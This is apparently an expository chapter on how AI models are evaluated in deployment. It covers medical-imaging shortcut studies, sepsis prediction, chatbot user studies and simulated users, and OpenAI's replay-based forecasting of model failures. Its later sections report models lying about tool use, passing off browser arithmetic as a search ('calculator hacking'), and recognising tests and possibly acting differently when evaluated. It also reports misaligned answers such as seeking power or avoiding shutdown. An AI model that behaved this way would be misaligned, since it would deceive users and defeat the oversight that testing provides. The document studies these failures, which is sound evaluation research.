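In a paired-prompt audit, researchers choose every request in advance, so they can't see what a worried patient would have left out of the message or whether a nurse would have acted on the answer. To find out, they have to study a model where people use it or recruit people to use it. Hospitals have the longest record of such studies, though the early ones tested models far simpler than today's chatbots.

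### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. (Mount Sinai's labels counted a case whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which explains some of the difference.)

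A neural network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, meaning that it ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93.1% of the time. Its AUC on the Indiana images was 0.815.

The network also did worse on each of its own hospitals, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The pooled score was higher than both because recognising the hospital raised it. By the rates above, about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. A rule that ignores the image and ranks everyone from Mount Sinai above everyone from NIH gets all of those pairs right. It ties on the roughly 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, and ties count half, so its AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and got 0.861.

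A second network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To measure the effect on diagnosis, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital.

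| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the model scored on data from the hospitals it was trained on and the lower it scored on data from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

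The usual test missed this because its images came from the same hospitals as the training images, so the shortcut worked on both. The retina models that D'Amour and colleagues trained also performed similarly until they were tested on images from an unfamiliar camera. Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

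Most of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 comes from an inflated score at the hospitals where the model was trained. Its score in Indiana, 0.815, is slightly better than its score at Mount Sinai alone. The fall is often misread as the model performing worse in Indiana.

Researchers have since found similar drops in other models. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review in which most deep-learning models did worse on outside data, almost a quarter of them by more than 0.10. Outside tests are still relatively rare, according to *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 review.

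### A collapsed-lung detector that found treated patients

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network that Zech had trained and released, using the same NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed often had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

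The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore performed worse on untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill, than on those already treated with a drain, which are usually harmless.

The deployment characteristic here is the stage of care. An emergency department would use such a model mainly on untreated patients, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. The original test did not reveal the problem because its labels recorded only whether a lung had collapsed. A test at another hospital could easily have missed it too, because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues had warned that a model may perform well at every site and still have little clinical use.

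Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unrecorded subgroups *hidden stratification* and tried three ways of finding them. An expert can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test cases, but may leave one out. An expert can instead look for a pattern in the errors, as the radiologist did, though rare subgroups are easy to overlook. Software can also sort the cases into clusters by the network's internal activations and compare their error rates. In the collapsed-lung data, drains appeared in 17% of the cases in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one, so a person comparing the two clusters would probably have spotted the difference. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the subgroups.

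Search methods have improved since then, but routine practice has changed less. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that the standard approach is still to divide test data by recorded categories, which can't reveal a subgroup that nobody recorded. It also notes that clustering a network's activations may miss a failing subgroup, because the network learns to discard details that don't help its task, and these may include the detail that defines the subgroup. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes another way to find subgroups when records are incomplete.

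### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical records software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. The AUC was 0.63. The model sent alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 with sepsis. Of the stays with alerts, 12% involved sepsis.

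Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes most of the discrepancy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it was partly predicting that doctors would recognise sepsis, often from signs they already had. The Michigan team removed scores from after a clinician had acted.

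Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The failure depends on how a hospital bills, whom it treats and how soon its doctors act. The Michigan result came from only one health system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests of this version, so Michigan's figure was a poor guide to results at other hospitals.

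#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It performed better than the old version at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poorer patients.

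The sites still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to send an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. False alarms remain common, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops within 12 hours.

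Across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity, the model performed about as well as each group's rate of sepsis would predict. An audit that varied only the patient's identity, like those in the previous section, would probably have passed the model and missed how much its performance depends on the hospital.

The new study counts a case as sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody recognised doesn't count as a miss. This is a weaker form of a difficulty from 2021. Wong, Currey and colleagues also measured the model's performance before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, and the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

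According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version as of August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Testing again at every site

Cases like these led Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) to argue, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, that hospitals should stop treating one good result on outside data as proof that a model works. Researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available rather than because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) adds that patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time.

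A model that performs well at one institution can also perform worse there later. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It scored 0.76 on patients from one institution and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over an overlapping period that ran almost a year longer.

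Youssef and colleagues propose that each hospital first run the model on its own past records. The hospital would then run the model in *silent mode*, recording the predictions without showing them to clinicians, and compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. It would use the new data to adjust the model before anyone relies on it, then repeat the tests for as long as the model is in use.

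*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, guidance from researchers in 2026, mostly supports this. It recommends the same progression from past records to silent testing, followed where appropriate by a study of the effect on care, but it also treats tests at other institutions as especially important for a model meant to be used beyond one site. Keeping those outside tests seems better, because a hospital choosing between two products needs some evidence before it installs either. Wong, Currey and colleagues say, however, that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them internally.

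Youssef and colleagues give no cost figures. For a small hospital, the hardest thing to obtain may be enough patients. To estimate the share of cases that a model catches, when the true share is 60%, to within five percentage points either way takes about

$$\frac{1.96^2\times0.6\times0.4}{0.05^2}\approx370$$

cases of sepsis. MetroHealth had 1,850 in just over a year, so it could collect that many in two and a half months. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would need about two years, by which time the model or the patients might have changed. It could settle for a margin of ten points and finish in about six months. But if it wanted the five-point margin for a group that makes up a tenth of its cases, it would need about 20 years.

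Small hospitals could pool their results, provided they also report each site separately, because pooling inflated the pneumonia model's score. Local testing also produces an average unless somebody breaks the results down, so a hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs already have drains would also see a good score for the collapsed-lung detector.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

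A test of a chatbot also has to cover how people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked each to imagine up to two of ten medical scenarios happening at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led to their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

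When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

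The transcripts show where information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the necessary facts, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. Many users also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

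The drop from 94.9% may be somewhat exaggerated, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem, because people wrote the answers in both groups.

Scores on exam questions didn't predict these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical licensing benchmark questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users had scored below 20% in the study.

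#### Simulated patients in the same experiment

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment in 300 conversations with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. A developer who relied on these simulations would have expected much better results than real people got.

The simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, while real people varied. A ten-point rise in the simulated score for choosing the right action went with a rise of two to three points in the human score, compared with ten points if the prediction were perfect. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and human scores.

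The participants were imagining their symptoms, which may have made them less careful than a sick person would be. All three models are also now old. Newer models would probably do better when given the full scenarios. It is less clear that their users would do better, because that also depends on getting the details users leave out and making the most important suggestion stand out.

### How well simulated users represent different groups

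Simulated users are popular because they are cheap and work in any language. A tester could create thousands of them for each country a product serves, so it matters whether they resemble the people there.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service requests such as returning an order. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers replaced it with people from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, who each attempted four of 18 shopping tasks in English. The agent was always GPT-4o.

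They sorted the tasks into six levels by how often simulated customers succeeded, then calculated

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_i w_i\,\left|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\right|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level. Zero would mean that simulated customers predict human success exactly.

| Group | Tasks completed (%) | Calibration error (points) |
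|---|---:|---:|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |

The gap between the two American dialects was statistically significant after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI, but the differences between countries were not. The oldest group of dialect speakers had only 22 people, so its figure could easily be off by ten points.

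Some of the calibration error is probably an artefact, because the researchers ran each task only five times to set its level. If simulated customers complete a task one time in five on average, there is a 33% chance that they fail all five runs. The task then lands in the bottom level, where people would seem to do surprisingly well. This can't explain the gap between dialects, since every group drew its tasks from the same pool.

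Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with humans. Human customers caused the failure more often than simulated ones did, by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A developer who worked from the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and neglect its ability to cope with a confused customer.

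Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 tasks in the benchmark with 451 people and compared these people with 31 simulators. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, success rate and ratings of the agent matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which raised the agent's success rate. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

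Telling a simulator which group to represent can introduce a different error. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated survey answers with real ones and found that four models greatly overstated how well demographic identity predicts people's attitudes. Simulated users could therefore write too much alike, which would hide gaps between groups, and also hold overly stereotyped beliefs, which would exaggerate those gaps.

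#### Simulated patients who are less polite

Medical simulators have similar faults. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) found that simulated Chinese patients were too polite, orderly and medically coherent. *VeriSim* (2026) makes simulated patients communicate less clearly, which reduced the accuracy of one medical model, Meditron-70B, from 78.4% to 62.8%. Human reviewers rated these patients 4.05 out of 5 for realism, but that doesn't show that results with them predict how often a chatbot fails with real patients. Checking this requires real conversations, which privacy rules often make unavailable. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) instead uses conversations with actors trained to play patients.

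Simulation is more convincing for discovering failures than for counting them. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to test WhatsApp health chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. They based these users on earlier conversations with each service, and local experts corrected them until they seemed representative. The simulated users misspelled drug names, mixed Hindi with English and expressed worry about the cost of care.

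The chatbots usually recognised an emergency at first, then changed their advice when the user minimised it without adding new medical information. One agreed with a pregnant user that her vaginal bleeding was not a problem. Another agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection, a new headache and sensitivity to light. The lead authors work for UserTrace, which makes the tool, so they have an interest in showing that it finds problems. But a developer can judge these examples without trusting the company, and fix the fault without knowing how many real patients would have triggered it.

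### Few sites, slow results and tangled causes

Field studies can show that a model serves one place or group badly, but they often can't show why. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the sepsis model may have done better at some sites because they had more sepsis that began before patients reached the hospital, fewer complex cases, or faster blood tests. With only four health systems, no analysis could separate these explanations. The dialect gap in the shopping study is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have handled the dialect badly or the groups may have read the instructions differently. A paired-prompt audit could test the first explanation by rewriting the same messages in the other dialect.

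The results also arrive late. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, after developers had replaced the models in the study.

Good study design can remove some of the confusion. At Michigan, the model's AUC for sepsis rose from 0.63 in the first study to 0.82 in the second, but the patients and the definition of sepsis had changed along with the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore kept the old version running in the background and scored the same patients with both versions. The new version still did better, and neither the patients nor the definition could explain that difference.

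## Replaying real conversations before release

Field studies take too long for a developer who plans to release a model next month, and simulated users don't behave enough like real ones. But a developer whose product is already in use has a record of what real people typed and which details they left out. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such records to test new models at OpenAI. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has an unreleased model write the next reply in past real conversations to predict how it will behave in use.

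Unlike the training experiments, replay also presents each cue as often as it appeared in users' own messages.

### How the method works

Suppose the new model is GPT-5.4 and people are currently using GPT-5.2. The researchers pick user messages from recent conversations, with every message equally likely to be chosen. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and delete the rest. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply in an environment meant to match the real product.

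An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list and write fixed instructions for an AI grader, which labels each reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast. In their notation, for failure type $c$,

$$r_c(5.4\rightarrow5.2)\approx r_c(5.4),$$

where the left side is the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's prefixes and the right side is its rate in real use. After release, the same grader labels real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

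The method simulates only one reply per conversation, because the user's next message would depend on that reply. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary tests. But a replay can't show what people do with an answer. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, many participants failed to pick out the right suggestion after the chatbot gave it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

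Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 types of failure, such as harassment, encouraging self-harm and lying about tool use.

The comparison was OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine of the 20 types of failure. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had answered the test prompts unsafely, so the test predicted no change. In the five cases where only one method was right, it was the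 simulation. If the two methods were equally good, a split that one-sided would occur one time in 16.

Predicting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 failures, or about seven, when the real number is ten. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

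| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, while assuming no change since GPT-5.2 would have given a figure about three times too low.

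The simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It scored better on 11 of the 20 failure types, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). It beat the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but on only three of the nine that changed less, and a developer doesn't know before release which failures will change.

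The researchers registered their forecasts in March 2026 and revised them in April, after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. They later found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. With the wrong figure, the p-value was 0.20.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations. The users' messages therefore matched those in real use, so any difference from the real rates, apart from chance, had to come from the replay environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

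The environment has improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 for the same kind of check on GPT-5.5. But OpenAI had changed its method so much that it couldn't fairly compare its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, 40% more than GPT-5.5.

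The automated audit would also have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, was released. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence about how often the audit would miss rarer kinds.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. This *evaluation awareness* has already influenced the results of alignment tests, according to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. A conditional failure might appear only when the model thinks nobody is testing it, so an audit could find equal treatment of two groups that the model treats unequally in use. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring and lending audit, the models usually identified the purpose as a fairness test when the applications differed only in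 the names.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests, which included coding, maths and alignment tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, OpenAI reports, 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

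This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it had noticed at the time. Two other measures were based on the model's written reasoning during the original task. Statements that it was in an alignment test appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs of such tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about graders or oversight more generally appeared in 0.84% to 76% of test runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the results for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

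The few real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests were mostly from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, it may treat students differently from other users. Williams and colleagues didn't examine this.

### Who and what the replay leaves out

The replay covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded:

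- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations;
- the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products;
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent;
- temporary chats and chats by OpenAI's employees;
- conversations with attached files.

The sample would leave out many of the people described in earlier sections. A coding assistant sold in many countries would normally reach the model through the API, so the sample would contain none of its customers' requests. It would also exclude a hospital that uses ChatGPT Enterprise and a patient who uploads a test result instead of typing it out. People who withhold their data may differ from those who share it, for example because they discuss more sensitive subjects. OpenAI ran its GPT-5.6 forecast only for Sol, the most expensive of three models, and the cheaper Terra and Luna may attract different users.

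Williams and colleagues replayed one set of coding conversations, about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. An agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be dangerous. They therefore had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. When a GPT-5.4 judge compared a real and an imitated continuation side by side, it picked the imitation as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it did so 11.6% of the time.

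OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar replay of employees' tasks, which forecast about 53% fewer serious flags for misaligned behaviour with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't directly measure safety for outside customers, because they use the model differently.

The list of failures is also narrow. None of the 20 types covers insecure code, ordinary factual mistakes or needless refusals, which many of the audits looked for. "Fabricated facts" counts only cases in which the model's reasoning shows that the fact was made up. The method could cover the missing types if someone wrote graders for them, but those graders would have to work equally well in every language. Lee and colleagues' best judges for English were noticeably less accurate in Korean.

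### Why a representative sample still hides a group

Williams and colleagues report rates by type of failure and, for three of the models, by week. Neither the paper nor its appendices give rates by country, language or kind of user.

Because the sampling is uniform, each group counts in proportion to its traffic, as in the averaging formula from the theory section. In an invented example, a failure occurs in 30 of every 100,000 replies, and a new model makes it five times as common for a group with 2% of the traffic. The overall rate rises from 30 to 32.4, an increase of 8%, far smaller than the method's usual error. The group's rate would have to rise 26-fold to raise the overall rate by a factor of 1.5.

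Sorting the same replies by group would help. A sample of 700,000 contains about 14,000 replies from the group, which would include about four failures at the old rate and 21 at the new one. OpenAI removes account-linked identifiers before it analyses conversations, which protects users but may remove some of the information needed for sorting. Software can still identify the language from the text.

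The search for new kinds of failure has the same weakness. With 700,000 replies, Williams and colleagues could claim to detect a new failure only if it affected at least 2.9 in every 100,000 replies, assuming their auditor notices anything that occurs ten times. A new failure confined to a group with 2% of the traffic could occur in nearly one in 700 of that group's replies and still fall below the threshold.

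Uniform sampling also gives more weight to people who send more messages, so someone who sends 100 a day has 100 times the influence on the result of someone who sends one. If a group uses the product less because it serves them badly, the failures they encounter count for less.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed OpenAI's move from testing on difficult prompts to testing on production traffic and didn't much mind successful jailbreaks "so long as hateful outputs are rare in practice." That standard is reasonable for the average user, but hateful replies that are rare overall could still be common for the people they insult.

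#### People who are not yet users

Past traffic can't represent people the product has never served. If a company launches in a new country, replaying more old conversations won't show how the model handles requests from there. If a condition never occurs in the test, Srivastava's lower bound on the worst-case error doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

Existing users change too, and Williams and colleagues list new tools, world events and the seasons among the reasons. Failure rates typically varied more over the weeks one model was in service than they did between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues suggest that sampling only the latest conversations might improve the forecasts. They also warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

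### A public version for outside auditors

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. They collected about a million conversations in 68 languages. English accounted for 53% of the messages and replies, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%.

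When Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models reply to 100,000 of these conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better, against 50% for guessing. Outside auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

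In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six failure types most closely related to AI agents, perhaps because WildChat is mostly short chats. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

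Unlike private data, WildChat can be used to run the same test on models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment tests, and for these the rankings from WildChat and Petri were almost identical (a correlation of 0.973). Sheahan and Carroll caution that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They also couldn't tell whether the rankings agree because WildChat reveals serious misalignment or because Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

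#### Splitting WildChat by country

WildChat records each user's country and state and the language of the conversation, so an auditor can sort the results by group. Neither of these replays did so. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and is large enough to make sorting by country practical for some countries. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found 37,845 conversations from Australia.

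That is enough to detect common failures but not rare ones. By the formula for comparing two groups, detecting the difference between a failure rate of 600 per 100,000 replies in Australia and 300 per 100,000 elsewhere takes about 5,200 Australian conversations. If the rates are 60 and 30, it takes about 52,000. Both figures assume that the comparison sample is much larger.

These figures assume that conversations are independent, but WildChat's aren't. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 network addresses that seemed to be shared or unusually busy, along with their 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. The remaining addresses still identify users only roughly.

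The users are also unusual. Zhao and colleagues hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and say that most users probably work in or around IT. Links on Reddit brought in others, and the lack of accounts may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own name. The Australians in WildChat may therefore resemble its Germans more than they resemble other Australians, which would hide a gap between the countries. People in different countries also ask for different things, so a gap between their results could come from differences in the requests.

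### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a replay of one million. The chance is about 10%. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. Failures this rare overall may still be much more common within a small group. If a group accounts for one conversation in 10,000 and the model fails in one in 1,000 of those, the overall rate is one in ten million.

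Testers can sample high-risk conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards, which is a form of stratified sampling. They can also extrapolate from a small test, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's output is partly random, so a prompt that got a safe reply this time may still have a small chance of a harmful one. The paper calls this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*, $p$. Testers can estimate $p$ by generating many replies to the same prompt or, for one specific harmful output, by calculating it from the model's word probabilities.

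To extrapolate, they convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p).$$

The score rises with $p$. For many kinds of data, statistical theory predicts that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $t$ is close to a straight line when $t$ is high:

$$\log\Pr(\psi>t)\approx at+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks $-\log p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor.

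Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the worst prompt in 100 typically has a probability of $10^{-8}$ of producing the harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-6}$. The tenfold increase in prompts has shrunk the exponent by a quarter. At the same rate, two more tenfold increases shrink it to about 4.5 and then 3.4, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should produce the harmful output about once in 2,400 tries.

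In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts about each substance, then used small samples to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

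Another experiment is more relevant to groups because it varied the setting. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different personalities and different jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as choosing to seek power or avoid shutdown. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by an average of 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The average error was 0.14 when no system prompt in the small sample made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The questions were artificial, but the result suggests that a developer could estimate how badly a model will behave in the worst of many ordinary settings after trying only a few hundred.

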